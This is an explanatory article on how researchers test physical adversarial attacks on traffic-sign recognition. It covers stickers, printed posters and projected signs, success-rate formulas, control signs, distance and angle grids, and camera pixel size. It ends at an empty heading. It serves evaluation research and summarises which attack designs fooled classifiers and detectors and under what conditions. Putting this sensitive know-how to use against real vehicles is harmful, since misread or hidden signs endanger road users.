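# How physical attacks on traffic signs are tested: distances, angles and drive-by runs

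## What these tests measure and how they began

A physical attack on a traffic sign changes or imitates a real sign so that camera-based recognition software gets it wrong. Attackers usually use simple means, such as stickers, a printed poster over the face of the sign, or a projected image. Researchers stage these attacks to learn how far to trust the sign recognition in driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They report the results as an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its stated goal. A trial may be one photograph, one video frame, one approach to the sign, or one complete drive, so similar rates can come from very different experiments.

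Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, drove towards it with a smartphone mounted on the car, and ran every tenth frame of the video through a neural network trained to distinguish 17 kinds of American road sign. The network classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45", the wrong sign the researchers had picked beforehand, in 84.8% of those frames, a much-cited rate. It classified an unaltered stop sign, filmed the same way, correctly in every sampled frame.

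The number is useful mainly because of that control. If the network reads the plain sign without error, the stickers probably cause the misreadings, rather than the camera or the street. The number also covers a range of distances, because the car was moving.

The researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so no software had to find it in the scene. When they tried looser, partly random crops, the network gave the chosen wrong answer 70% of the time on average, and some wrong answer 90% of the time. An average over frames does not show where the remaining 15.2% fell. The percentage would be the same whether the correct readings were scattered along the road or bunched just before the stop line, but the two patterns could have quite different consequences for a car. The vehicle only carried the phone, and no driving software acted on any of the readings.

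### From the camera to the car's response

*Automated driving as an AI application area*, an overview by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the general layout of an automated driving system. Cameras and other sensors feed an AI system, whose outputs either control the steering, brakes and accelerator directly or pass through conventional software first.

In a traffic-sign system, the camera delivers an image and a *detector* searches the full scene, draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a label with a confidence score. A *classifier* takes a picture already cropped to a single sign and picks the most probable label from a fixed list. Some systems use a detector alone, while others use a detector to locate signs and a classifier to name them. A *tracker* then links the detections from successive frames into one object and determines when that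 object exists or has gone, so one bad frame may have no effect. The result reaches the driver or the road only after this step, as a symbol on the dashboard or an input to the decision to brake.

A test can measure the result at any of these points. The 84.8% was measured at the classifier. A detector test uses whole frames and checks whether a box with the right label appeared. Measuring at the tracker requires a whole approach to the sign, and measuring at the vehicle requires a real or simulated car that shows a symbol or stops. Measurements further along the chain are more informative about road safety, but they make it harder to tell which component failed.

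The difference between an early and a late reading can be large. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were running. *SoK* (2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of AI in autonomous driving, had already called the lack of whole-system evaluation the most critical gap in method. In response, its authors built a shared test platform that combines simulation and real vehicles.

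### Hiding, appearing and misreading

Attacks differ in the error they are meant to cause. A *hiding attack* is meant to keep the system from detecting a real sign. An *appearing attack* is meant to make the system report a sign that is not there. BSI's examples are a traffic sign projected onto a building wall or shown on an electronic billboard, which a camera picks up much as it would a metal one. A *misreading attack* is meant to make the system mistake one sign for another.

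Misreading attacks are *targeted* if the attacker chooses the wrong sign in advance and *untargeted* if any wrong sign will do. Eykholt and colleagues also altered a Right Turn warning sign, with Stop as the target, and photographed it from 15 positions. The network classified the sign as Stop in 11 photographs, a targeted success rate of 73.33%. It classified the sign as Yield or Added Lane in the other four, which is also wrong, so the same photographs give an untargeted success rate of 100%.

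Even among targeted attacks, success depends on the original sign and the sign it is meant to be mistaken for. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compared three kinds of swap: speed signs read as the lowest limit, speed signs read as the highest, and stop signs read as speed signs. The last was the hardest, probably because a stop sign looks so unlike a speed sign. A success rate measured on one swap is therefore weak evidence about another.

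The kind of attack also limits where in the system a test can measure its effect. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of signs cannot register a hiding attack, since it returns some sign for any crop it receives. Hiding attacks must be measured at a detector or a later stage, and so must appearing attacks, which try to make the system find a sign in a scene that has none. Misreading attacks can be measured at either a classifier or a detector. An attack's appearance does not show which of the two it was built for. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) tests a sticker pattern modelled on earlier attacks against detectors, and notes that the resemblance is purely visual, since its own pattern works against classifiers.

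### Why success on an image file does not carry over

Most research on fooling neural networks began with image files. With an image file, the attacker sets the value of every pixel the network receives, and a change too faint for a person to notice can be enough. With a real sign, the attacker controls only the surface. A printer reproduces the colours imperfectly, daylight or headlights alter them further, and the camera blurs and resamples the image. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the picture and its shape shifts with the angle. Any of these changes can wipe out a fine pattern.

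Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed altered and clean versions on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a widely used detector, on the new photographs. For one method of attack, YOLO found 29% of the altered prints and 65% of the clean ones at 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered prints and 28% of the clean ones, so the extra metre removed almost the whole effect. Because the detector missed most of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, a miss at that distance is very little evidence about the attack.

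Distance may not always weaken an attack. Lu and colleagues also printed signs altered to fool a classifier, and for one of the methods they used, the gap between detection rates for clean and altered prints widened with distance. The detector found 67% of the clean prints and 47% of the altered ones at 0.5 metres, but 30% and 7% at 1.5 metres. They thought this was probably because these patterns were coarser and so held up better at a distance. The comparison used only 30 signs, but it fits their broader suggestion that a pattern works best at a particular distance and less well when viewed from nearer or farther away.

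Angle can also matter. In a separate laboratory trial, the detector labelled an altered sign a toilet when the camera was about 20 centimetres away at one angle, but labelled it correctly from the other angles. Lu and colleagues ran only this simple check on angle and called for a fuller experiment.

### Two answers in 2017, and a test design

The same team then tested altered signs on the road. They printed clean and altered stop signs on large posters, fixed them one at a time over an actual stop sign, and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen and the detector running live at two frames a second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in the rest, and Lu and colleagues attributed even those two mistakes to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. They argued that a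 car could cope by taking a running majority vote over frames, and that physical attacks of this kind might be a curiosity.

The road test was small, and the paper reports its results as observations, without a count of runs or frames. The detector also picked up the printed signs, including clean ones, later in the approach than a real stop sign, so the printing itself had made them harder to detect. More importantly, the attack methods came from work on image files and did not account for a moving viewpoint. The authors conceded that much of their attack on the detector was directed at outputs unrelated to the stop-sign label. They showed that those attacks failed, but explicitly left open whether anyone could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

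Eykholt and colleagues built patterns for that purpose and noted that no standardised method existed for testing them. They reasoned that a camera on an approaching car takes pictures at changing distances and angles, and that the car will probably combine its readings of several pictures by vote before it acts, so an attack has to work across the whole range to be a concern. They proposed two stages of testing. In *stationary tests* the experimenter photographs the sign from fixed, measured distances and angles. In *drive-by tests* a vehicle films the sign as it approaches and passes. Both stages include the clean sign, and an altered image counts as a success only if the matching clean one was read correctly. They argued that an attack with high success rates in both stages would probably work in common driving conditions.

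In their results, the second stage was not always harder than the first. The stickers that scored 84.8% from the moving car had scored 100% in the stationary test, but a similar design against a second network, trained mostly on German signs, scored 80% in the stationary test and 87.5% from the moving car.

These results do not quite refute Lu and colleagues, because the two teams tested different attack patterns on different systems. Lu and colleagues ran a detector on whole frames, while Eykholt and colleagues ran a classifier on hand-cropped signs. Eykholt and colleagues reported in the same paper that an improved version of their method could fool detectors, which need no cropping, but the 84.8% applies only to the classifier.

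### Borrowed designs and missing standards

Later papers kept the general procedure but changed the details. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) followed the original closely, photographing altered signs at set distances and angles and first checking that all four of its recognition models read the clean versions correctly. But its signs were A4 prints, and its distances included 0.5 metres. Half a metre from an A4 sheet corresponds to roughly one to two metres from a full-size stop sign, so its distances are not directly comparable with those in tests on real signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tried its attack on commercial sign-recognition systems, though only two of them and with two types of sign.

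Researchers have tried to make these tests comparable. *AdvScene* (2026) lists several attempts, including APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed attack patterns in natural scenes, and REAP, which inserts patterns into real driving images and corrects for geometry and light. Both still score separate images. Simulators allow whole drives under chosen weather, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, says that they cannot fully reproduce how a patch acts on a real traffic sign. *ALLUDE* (2026), which introduces its own simulator-based system, says that evaluation remains so fragmented that attacks are hard to compare.

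As of October 2026, no standards body appears to have adopted a test for physically altered traffic signs, but several documents cover related topics. The engineering association IEEE (2023) has a standard for testing the robustness of image recognition services. It covers adversarial attacks (inputs designed to cause errors), but its published abstract mentions neither physical signs nor vehicles. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models* was authorised as a project in March 2022, and IEEE lists it as still under way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI safety in production vehicles in general terms, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, provides a vocabulary for attacks, meant to inform later standards.

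Regulators' guidance is similarly general. WP.29 (2024), the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, recommends validating AI systems before deployment. The closest document to a procedure may be BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), which went to one of the forum's working parties in January 2025. As its title indicates, it concerns how to derive and check requirements, which is less specific than a fixed set of distances, angles and runs.

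Such a fixed test exists for ordinary signs. Under the Chinese standard GB/T 41798-2022, in Code of China's translation (2022), an automated vehicle drives on a long straight road with speed-limit signs at least 100 metres apart. Its software, hardware and load may not change during the test, and it must pass three times out of three. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, Chinese experts met again in October 2025 to discuss several drafts, including one on test methods for vehicle perception systems. SESEC's account of the meeting does not mention altered signs.

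## Defining a success and choosing control signs

There is no standard test for altered signs, so each research team decides what counts as a success and what to compare the altered sign with. Those choices can change the success rate by tens of percentage points, even when the video is the same.

### The formula and its condition

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, gave a formula for scoring stationary tests. The experimenter photographs the clean sign and the altered sign from the same distance and angle, which makes a pair. A pair counts as a trial only if the network reads the clean sign correctly. The trial is a success if the network also reads the altered sign as the target. In symbols:

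$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{f(A(c^{d,g})) = y^* \ \text{and}\ f(c^{d,g}) = y\}}{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\{f(c^{d,g}) = y\}}$$

Here $c^{d,g}$ is the photograph of the clean sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, $A(c^{d,g})$ is the matching photograph of the altered sign, and $C$ is the whole set of clean photographs. The network's answer is $f$, the true sign is $y$ and the target is $y^*$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if false, so each sum counts pairs. For an untargeted attack, $f(A(c^{d,g})) \neq y$ replaces the first statement.

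Suppose an experimenter takes 20 pairs and the network reads the clean sign correctly in 16. It reads the altered sign as the target in 12 pairs, but in three of those it also misread the clean sign. The formula excludes those three and gives 9 out of 16, or 56%, while a plain count gives 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The condition excludes distances and angles at which the network cannot read even a plain sign, for example because the sign is too small in the picture or covered by glare. It matters most for hiding attacks, since a detector that cannot see a distant sign will miss it with or without the attack. When Lu and colleagues ran their detector on 100 photographs of ordinary stop signs taken from a car, it found the sign in only 30% of them, because many were far away. If every miss counted as a success, an attack that did nothing would score 70% on those photographs.

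*REAP* (2022), the benchmark that inserts attack patterns into real driving photographs, applies the same condition to detectors. It counts a sign only if the detector found it without the patch. One detector, which the researchers had hardened by training it on attacked images, missed 18.7% of signs with a small patch and 17.4% with no patch, so the first figure overstates the patch's effect. The attack's conditional success rate was 5.1%. The unhardened version of the same detector missed 50.5% with the patch and 20.2% without, for a conditional rate of 39.2%.

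The hardened detector's miss rate rose by only 1.3 percentage points, less than the 5.1% success rate would suggest, probably because the detector also found some patched signs that it had missed when they were clean. The formula ignores these recoveries, so even a harmless sticker will have a success rate above zero if the detector's results vary at random. An experimenter can measure this effect by photographing the clean sign twice and scoring the second set as if the sign had been altered. Eykholt and colleagues filmed the clean sign on two consecutive drives with no misreadings, so this check would have given them a rate of zero.

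For the same reason, the condition excluded nothing in their own tests, so the denominator was the number of photographs or frames. This also meant they did not have to match frames between drives. They applied a similar formula to the drive-by videos, but the car's speed varied between 0 and 20 mph, so the twelfth frame of one drive may not show the sign from the same distance as the twelfth frame of another. If the network fails to recognize the clean sign over part of the approach, testers have to match the frames by distance or by the size of the sign in the picture for the formula to be meaningful.

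### What to divide by

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, scored their drive-by tests differently. They mounted printed signs on a pole and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at roughly 16 km/h. Their software processed every fifth frame, first searching for circular shapes and then classifying whatever it found. They counted the frames in which the software detected the sign and gave it the target label, then divided by the number of frames in which it detected the sign at all. (The printed formula has "misclassified" in the numerator, which would make the score untargeted, but the accompanying text specifies the target class and the paper deals only with targeted attacks.)

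By this rule, altered traffic signs scored 92.82%, patterns on blank signs 96.51%, and altered company logos 52.50%. Each figure averages the rates for two signs, and each rate comes from three runs. At 16 km/h a car covers 25 metres in under six seconds, so the software gets about 34 frames per run. With so few frames, the second decimal place means very little.

Dividing by detections is reasonable if the aim is to learn how a classifier labels the crops it receives. But it doesn't measure how often the software detects the sign, so a sign that it fails to detect for most of the approach can still score 100%.

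*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests an appearing attack called DiffSign and calculates its success rate as a share of all frames. A frame in which the detector finds nothing therefore counts as a failure, even at the far end of a 30-metre approach. Against YOLO v4, one of the detectors tested, a false stop sign succeeded in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Its average success rate was 64%, which would probably be much higher if frames without a detection were excluded.

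Some rules are mixed. The formula for digital tests in *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which tests patterns in fluorescent ink, counts a success only when the network reads the clean sign correctly and the altered one wrongly, but it divides by the number of all images. No attack can therefore score higher than the network's accuracy on clean signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) scores each sign that the driver has to react to, rather than each frame.

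An invented example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. A car films a stop sign twice, for 100 frames each time, first clean and then with stickers meant to turn it into a speed-limit sign. The two videos match frame by frame. In the first 40 frames, the sign is too far away and the system detects nothing in either video. In the last 60, it reads the clean sign correctly every time. It reads the altered sign as a speed limit in 18 of those frames and as Stop in 2, and detects nothing in the other 40.

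| What counts as a success | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign read as a speed limit | Frames in which the system detected the altered sign | 18/20 = 90% |
| Altered sign read as a speed limit | Frames in which it read the clean sign correctly | 18/60 = 30% |
| Altered sign read as a speed limit | All frames | 18/100 = 18% |
| Clean sign read correctly, altered sign misread or missed | Frames in which it read the clean sign correctly | 58/60 = 97% |
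| Clean sign read correctly, altered sign misread or missed | All frames | 58/100 = 58% |

The 90% and the 18% come from the same 18 frames. The 18% also depends on when recording started. Starting 100 frames earlier would halve it, even though the attack would be the same. Dividing by correct readings of the clean sign avoids both problems but requires a second drive.

### Targeted and untargeted scores

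The altered Right Turn sign succeeded in 11 of 15 photographs as a targeted attack and in all 15 as an untargeted one. In three of the four photographs that missed the target, the network classified the sign as Added Lane, another warning sign. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that warning signs look so alike that small changes are enough to make a network confuse them. The gap was smaller for a stop sign with stickers, tested on their second network. That network classified the sign as the target, Speed Limit 80, in 12 of 15 photographs, as Keep Right in one and as Stop in two, giving success rates of 80% targeted and 87% untargeted.

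A detector can also return nothing, which can make the untargeted success rate much higher than the targeted one. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to make a detector label it a person. They drove towards it across a parking lot from about 200 feet away, at 5 to 15 mph, and ran the detector on all 405 frames. It reported a person in 190 frames, a stop sign in one, and nothing around the altered sign in the other 214. The targeted success rate was 46.9% (190 of 405), and the untargeted rate was 99.8% (404 of 405).

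The sign was built as a misreading attack but worked more often as a hiding attack (52.8%). Counting only frames with a detection, as *DARTS* does, raises the targeted success rate to 190 out of 191, or 99.5%.

Chen and colleagues filmed two more signs. For the one with "sports ball" as its target, the detector reported a sports ball in 160 of 445 frames, a sports ball together with an apple in one, and nothing in 284. The other had no particular target, and in 367 frames the detector reported a bird six times and otherwise nothing. The detector never reported a stop sign for either. All three signs therefore have untargeted rates at or near 100%, although a car may brake if its detector reports a person but drive on if it reports nothing.

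Researchers disagree about which success rate to report as the main result. Sitawarin and colleagues considered only targeted attacks because they thought them more realistic for an attacker. Eykholt and colleagues also gave untargeted rates for their looser crops because they considered failing to report the correct sign a safety risk, whatever the system reports instead. For the second network, those rates were 60% targeted and 100% untargeted. Both positions are defensible, but a team that chooses its goal after seeing the results can nearly always pick the larger number. Publishing the count for every outcome, as Chen and colleagues did, lets readers calculate the rate they need.

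### Confidence thresholds and stray detections

A detector normally discards results with confidence scores below a set threshold. Chen and colleagues lowered this threshold from the software's default of 50% to 30%, and described the change as stricter on the attacker. It is stricter when the attack aims to hide the sign, because a stop sign detected with 30% to 50% confidence now counts against the attack, but it can be more lenient for a targeted attack, where detecting a person at that confidence now counts in the attack's favour.

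Their indoor photographs show both effects. At the 30% threshold, the detector labelled the altered sign a person from 13 of 15 positions (87%). Its confidence was below 50% in four of those 13 photographs, so the default threshold of 50% would have reduced the targeted rate to nine of 15 (60%). The untargeted rate would have stayed at 93%. For the pattern with no particular target, the default threshold would have raised the untargeted rate from 73% to 80%, because one stop-sign detection had a confidence of exactly 30% and would no longer have counted.

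A classifier without a threshold returns its top answer, however low its confidence. In the Right Turn test, the network's confidence in Stop was as low as 13% and exceeded 50% only once, so ignoring readings below 50% would have left only one of the 11 successes. With the same cutoff, the stop-sign stickers that scored 100% in the stationary test would have kept 11 of their 15 successes.

Sitawarin and colleagues used a confidence threshold and discarded readings below it as false detections. If the discarded frames are also excluded from the total used to calculate the success rate, as the wording of the rule implies, then raising the threshold can raise the success rate by removing low-confidence frames.

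Fixing the threshold in advance, using clean signs, is safer. *REAP* chose the value that best balanced missed signs against false detections on a separate set of images, and also reported a score averaged over many thresholds. The averaged score is harder to interpret, but nobody can tune it by choosing a convenient threshold.

The position of the detection matters too, particularly for appearing attacks. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which tests patches that pedestrians carry, counts a false stop sign only if the detected box overlaps the patch. Otherwise, a background billboard that the detector mistook for a stop sign would add to the attack's score. Testers also need this check when a real sign and an altered one stand side by side, so that a correct detection of one doesn't count as a detection of the other.

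### Control signs

An unaltered sign in the same place and light shows whether the system can read a real sign there. Chen and colleagues put a purchased stop sign beside the altered one, so each frame had its own control and they did not have to match two videos. The detector found the real sign in all 405 frames of the "person" drive and throughout the other two drives, so distance, motion blur and weather are very unlikely to have caused its 404 failures on the altered sign.

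Comparing the altered sign with the control does not rule out printing as a cause of the detector's errors, because the altered sign was a print and the control was not. Lu and colleagues found that their detector picked up even clean prints later than a real stop sign. They attributed the delay to the prints being smaller and blurrier, and to real signs being brighter and more reflective. These differences may also explain some of the 214 frames in which Chen and colleagues' detector found nothing, especially any from the far end of the approach. The 190 frames in which it reported a "person" are harder to explain this way.

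A clean printed copy closes this gap if it matches the altered print in printer, material, size and mounting. All four networks in *The Outline of Deception* read its clean prints correctly, so printing alone probably doesn't explain the attack's success rate of nearly 80% against networks whose workings the attacker knew. The real sign is still worth including, because a clean print that the system detects late doesn't represent the sign on the street well. If the attack uses stickers on a metal sign, the same sign without the stickers serves as both controls. Fluorescent ink allows an even closer comparison because it is nearly invisible until an ultraviolet lamp lights it, so the experimenter can produce the control by switching the lamp off.

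How the experimenter scores the control also matters. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* moved a camera towards printed signs pinned to a white wall, and used a video of an unaltered stop sign as its baseline. The attack success rate on that sign was 0% for all six models, meaning that no model classified it as the target. This doesn't show that every model classified it as Stop, because a blurred frame misclassified as some third sign would also score zero.

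Neither a clean metal sign nor a clean print can show that the attack's design matters. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that their condition ensures that the added pattern caused the error. The condition does point to the stickers as the cause, but any stickers covering that much of the sign might have had the same effect. To find out, the experimenter needs to test a sign with meaningless stickers of the same total area. If its success rate is nearly as high as the attack's, the test has mostly measured the effect of covering part of a sign.

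Chen and colleagues show four photographs of stop signs affected by things such as stickers, graffiti and weather. Their detector recognised all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%. This hints that ordinary clutter is often harmless, but they selected these examples and did not match the covered area to that of their attack.

It is also hard to ensure that a control sticker is "meaningless", because a black rectangle could accidentally work as an attack if it is in the wrong place. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) made attacks from everyday stickers by changing only their position and rotation. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) attacks with plain black or white stickers, placed in the same position on every sign. Eykholt and colleagues likewise found that position affected the result, and they looked for the sign's weak areas before designing their stickers.

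Two versions of the sticker control would help to separate these effects. In the first, the experimenter puts plain stickers in exactly the same positions as the attack stickers, to test whether the pattern has any effect beyond that of the placement. In the second, the experimenter puts stickers of the same area in several random positions and averages the results.

Appearing attacks need other controls because there is no real sign to leave unaltered. The natural choice is the same object without the pattern. Sitawarin and colleagues ran their classifier on 100 randomly transformed versions of each original image. For plain logos, the labels varied and confidence was low. For plain coloured discs, confidence was high, but the label depended on the angle and brightness. An untargeted score that counts any traffic sign as a success would therefore include errors that a blank disc causes without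 the attack. A real sign of the target type is also useful as a ceiling. The DiffSign researchers suggested that YOLO v4 may be poor at detecting small objects, and filming a real stop sign from 25 to 30 metres away would show how much of the drop to 17% came from the detector.

### When the system misses the clean sign

The formula excludes any position where the system misses the clean sign. If the system misses it at every position at a given distance, the success rate there is zero divided by zero. That result should be left blank, because 0% would suggest that the attack failed and 100% would suggest that it worked.

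The success rate is less reliable when the detector finds few of the clean signs. When Lu and colleagues photographed their A4 prints from 1.5 metres, the detector found only 28 of 100 clean prints, so only those 28 pairs would have counted as trials. They instead divided the detection rate for altered prints by the rate for clean ones. For one attack method the result was 118%, because the detector found 33% of the altered prints. It is doubtful that the attack made the signs easier to detect, since a difference of five prints in 100 could well be chance. The ratio also doesn't show whether the detector found the clean and altered prints from the same pairs.

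Lu and colleagues recommended taking several pictures in the same setting because they found that a detector's own errors are fairly random, while the effects of an attack are consistent. For example, an experimenter can photograph each sign ten times at each position and count the position only if the system reads the clean sign correctly in at least nine photographs. A single lucky reading is then not enough to include a position where the system is unreliable.

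Excluding trials in which the detector misses the clean sign also changes which stretch of road the average covers. If one detector recognises a clean sign from 60 metres and another only from 20, the first detector's success rate covers three times as much road as the second's. The two detectors can be compared only over the last 20 metres, so papers should report the number of excluded trials at each distance alongside the success rate.

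## Laying out a stationary grid of distances and angles

In a stationary test, a set of fixed camera positions, or *grid*, represents a car's approach to the sign. Each photograph usually counts equally towards the success rate, so a grid with many positions close to the sign gives the last few metres a lot of weight.

### The 15-position grid

Eykholt and colleagues chose 15 positions. An angle of 0° is directly in front of the sign. They used five angles at 5 feet (0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°), three at 10 feet (0°, 15° and 30°), two each at 15 and 20 feet (0° and 15°), and only 0° at 25, 30 and 40 feet. Eight of the 15 positions are within 10 feet (about 3 metres) of the sign.

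The effect on the average is clearest for one of their weaker designs, stickers that imitate graffiti on a stop sign, with Speed Limit 45 as the target. The network gave the target label at 10 of the 15 positions, a success rate of 66.67%. It did so at 3 of the 8 positions within 10 feet and at all 7 farther away.

Other summaries of the same photographs are just as defensible. Counting only the head-on positions gives 6 out of 7, or 86%. Averaging within each distance first gives 84%, and keeps the five photographs from 5 feet from outweighing the single one from 40 feet. The average depends on the choice of positions, and a reader who has only the average can't correct for that.

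Chen and colleagues used the same 15 positions for their detector, and the split by distance was even sharper. Their "sports ball" sign had a targeted success rate of 40%. The detector detected a sports ball at one of the 8 positions within 10 feet, at neither of the two at 15 feet, and at all five from 20 feet outwards. At the closer positions, it mostly detected a cake.

Angle can matter more than distance. The stickers that had an 80% success rate against the second network of Eykholt and colleagues succeeded at all seven head-on positions and failed at three positions, all off to one side. It is hard to conclude more, because the grid includes angles of 30° and above only at 5 and 10 feet. There also seems to be only one photograph per position, so a single lucky or unlucky shot changes the average by almost 7 percentage points.

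Close positions can raise or lower the success rate, depending partly on the kind of attack. In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tested a hiding attack (stickers on a real stop sign) and an appearing attack (a 60 cm poster). They filmed each with a moving phone in 5-metre bands between 5 and 25 metres, at angles of 0°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The hiding attack succeeded in 70% of frames at 10 to 15 metres and 89% at 20 to 25 metres. It averaged 60% head-on and 83% at 60°. The appearing attack worked best close up and at narrow angles.

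As a control for the hiding attack, the team filmed the clean sign. The detector found it in about 85% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, averaged over the four angles. If the detector would also have missed the altered sign in the other 15%, excluding those frames lowers the attack's success rate at that distance only from 89% to about 87%, so poor detection of distant signs explains little of the increase with distance. With the same correction for angle, the success rate is about 59% head-on and 81% at 60°.

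The far end of the range can affect results as much as the near end. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a false stop sign had an average success rate of 64% against YOLO v4 over 30 metres, but 98% over the first 15 metres. Against another detector, Faster R-CNN, the study's false speed-limit sign succeeded in only 53% of frames within 5 metres, but in all frames between 5 and 15 metres.

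### The angles a passing car sees

A car doesn't normally drive straight at a traffic sign. The sign stands to one side, and as the car gets closer, the line from the camera to the sign swings outwards. If the sign faces straight down the road, the viewing angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)$$

where $s$ is the sideways offset between camera and sign and $d$ is the distance still to travel before the camera is level with the sign. For an offset of 3 metres, the results are:

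| Distance ahead | Angle from the passing car | Angles in the 15-position grid |
|---|---|---|
| 40 feet (12.2 m) | 14° | 0° |
| 30 feet (9.1 m) | 18° | 0° |
| 25 feet (7.6 m) | 21° | 0° |
| 20 feet (6.1 m) | 26° | 0°, 15° |
| 15 feet (4.6 m) | 33° | 0°, 15° |
| 10 feet (3.0 m) | 45° | 0°, 15°, 30° |
| 5 feet (1.5 m) | 63° | 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° |

The grid correctly uses wider angles at shorter distances, but at every distance the car's angle is larger than the largest one tested. The tested angles would match a sideways offset of about 1.5 metres, which puts the sign very near the side of the car. If the experimenter measures distance from the camera directly to the sign, a car passing 3 metres to the side never gets closer than 3 metres, so the 5-foot positions never occur.

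The viewing angle has little effect on the shape of the sign in the picture. On a straight road, a forward-facing camera points along the road, so its image plane is parallel to the face of the sign. All parts of the sign are then equally far ahead, and an ordinary lens shrinks them by the same factor. A stop sign therefore remains a regular octagon as it moves towards the edge of the frame.

That changes if the photographer turns the camera to face the sign, as Chen and colleagues did at every position. The sign's apparent width is then multiplied by the cosine of the angle, so at 60° it looks half as wide as it is high. Rotating the sign on its post while the camera stays put narrows it in the same way, but also changes how light falls on it. These views correspond better to a car that is turning or following a bend. Eykholt and colleagues listed turning, changing lanes and curved roads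 as the situations in which the camera's angle normally changes. That list leaves out the change in the line of sight on a straight road, but it is about right for the shape in the image.

At 5 feet and 60°, the attack failed for all three of Chen and colleagues' main altered signs, which the detector correctly reported as stop signs. They thought this was because they hadn't simulated the distortion from such a steep angle when designing the patterns. The failure matters for a car turning at a junction, but much less for one driving past. On a straight road, the viewing angle mainly affects reflections and where the sign appears in the frame.

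Some tests keep the angle fixed while the camera moves closer, as Zhao and colleagues did. At 0°, the camera moves straight towards the sign, which stays in the middle of the picture and grows. At 45°, the test doesn't match any ordinary approach, because a camera 25 metres from the sign is about 18 metres to one side of it. Such tests help separate the effects of distance and angle, but their average results don't represent what happens during a drive.

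If a sign is as wide as it is high, a reader can estimate the viewing angle from how narrow the sign looks in a published photograph. Zhao and colleagues did this with existing street images when designing their attack. They divided the width of the detector's bounding box by its height and took the arccosine, so a box three-quarters as wide as it is high suggests an angle of about 41°.

### Pixel size

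A recognition system receives pixels, and how many of them a sign covers depends on the camera as well as the distance. For a sign facing the camera,

$$\text{pixel size} = \frac{f \times W}{d}$$

where $W$ is the real width of the sign, $d$ its distance from the camera and $f$ the focal length in pixels. Camera makers usually quote the focal length in millimetres, and dividing it by the width of one pixel on the sensor converts it. An experimenter can also measure it directly. If a 0.76-metre sign is 114 pixels wide in a photograph taken from 10 metres, the focal length is 114 × 10 / 0.76, or 1,500 pixels.

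A standard 30-inch American stop sign is 0.76 metres wide. Two cameras would record it as follows:

| Distance | Focal length 1,000 pixels | Focal length 2,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 152 pixels | 304 pixels |
| 10 m | 76 pixels | 152 pixels |
| 20 m | 38 pixels | 76 pixels |
| 40 m | 19 pixels | 38 pixels |

The second camera records the sign as large at 20 metres as the first does at 10. If an attack stops working once the sign is narrower than 76 pixels, a team using the first camera will report a range of 10 metres and a team using the second will report 20, for the same stickers and the same software. If the software shrinks each picture from 1,920 to 640 pixels across before searching it, the focal length in pixels also falls to a third, and the sign in the second camera's picture at 20 metres shrinks from 76 pixels wide to about 25.

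Comparisons of range between papers are weak evidence of which attack works from farther away. Zhao and colleagues compared their hiding attack, effective up to 25 metres, with Chen and colleagues' attack, effective up to 12 metres. But 12 metres was the farthest position in the older indoor test, and the "sports ball" sign still worked there. Zhao and colleagues also filmed with phones, while Chen and colleagues took their indoor photographs with an 18–55 mm zoom lens. A sign is three times as wide in the picture at 55 mm as at 18 mm. The T2I-based study avoided part of this problem by using a camera with the same focal length and resolution as those in Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system.

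The focal length also determines when the sign leaves the picture. For a forward-facing camera, the centre of the sign reaches the edge of the frame when the distance ahead equals the offset times the focal length, divided by half the image width. With a 3-metre offset and an image 1,920 pixels wide, this happens at 3.1 metres for a focal length of 1,000 pixels and at 6.25 metres for 2,000 pixels. The sign would leave the first camera's frame before the car got as close as the eight positions within 10 feet, and the second camera's frame before it got as close as 12 of the 15 positions. For a car with either camera, the graffiti stickers' poor close-up results hardly matter, although a wider lens or a turn towards the sign would restore some of those views.

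### Small prints

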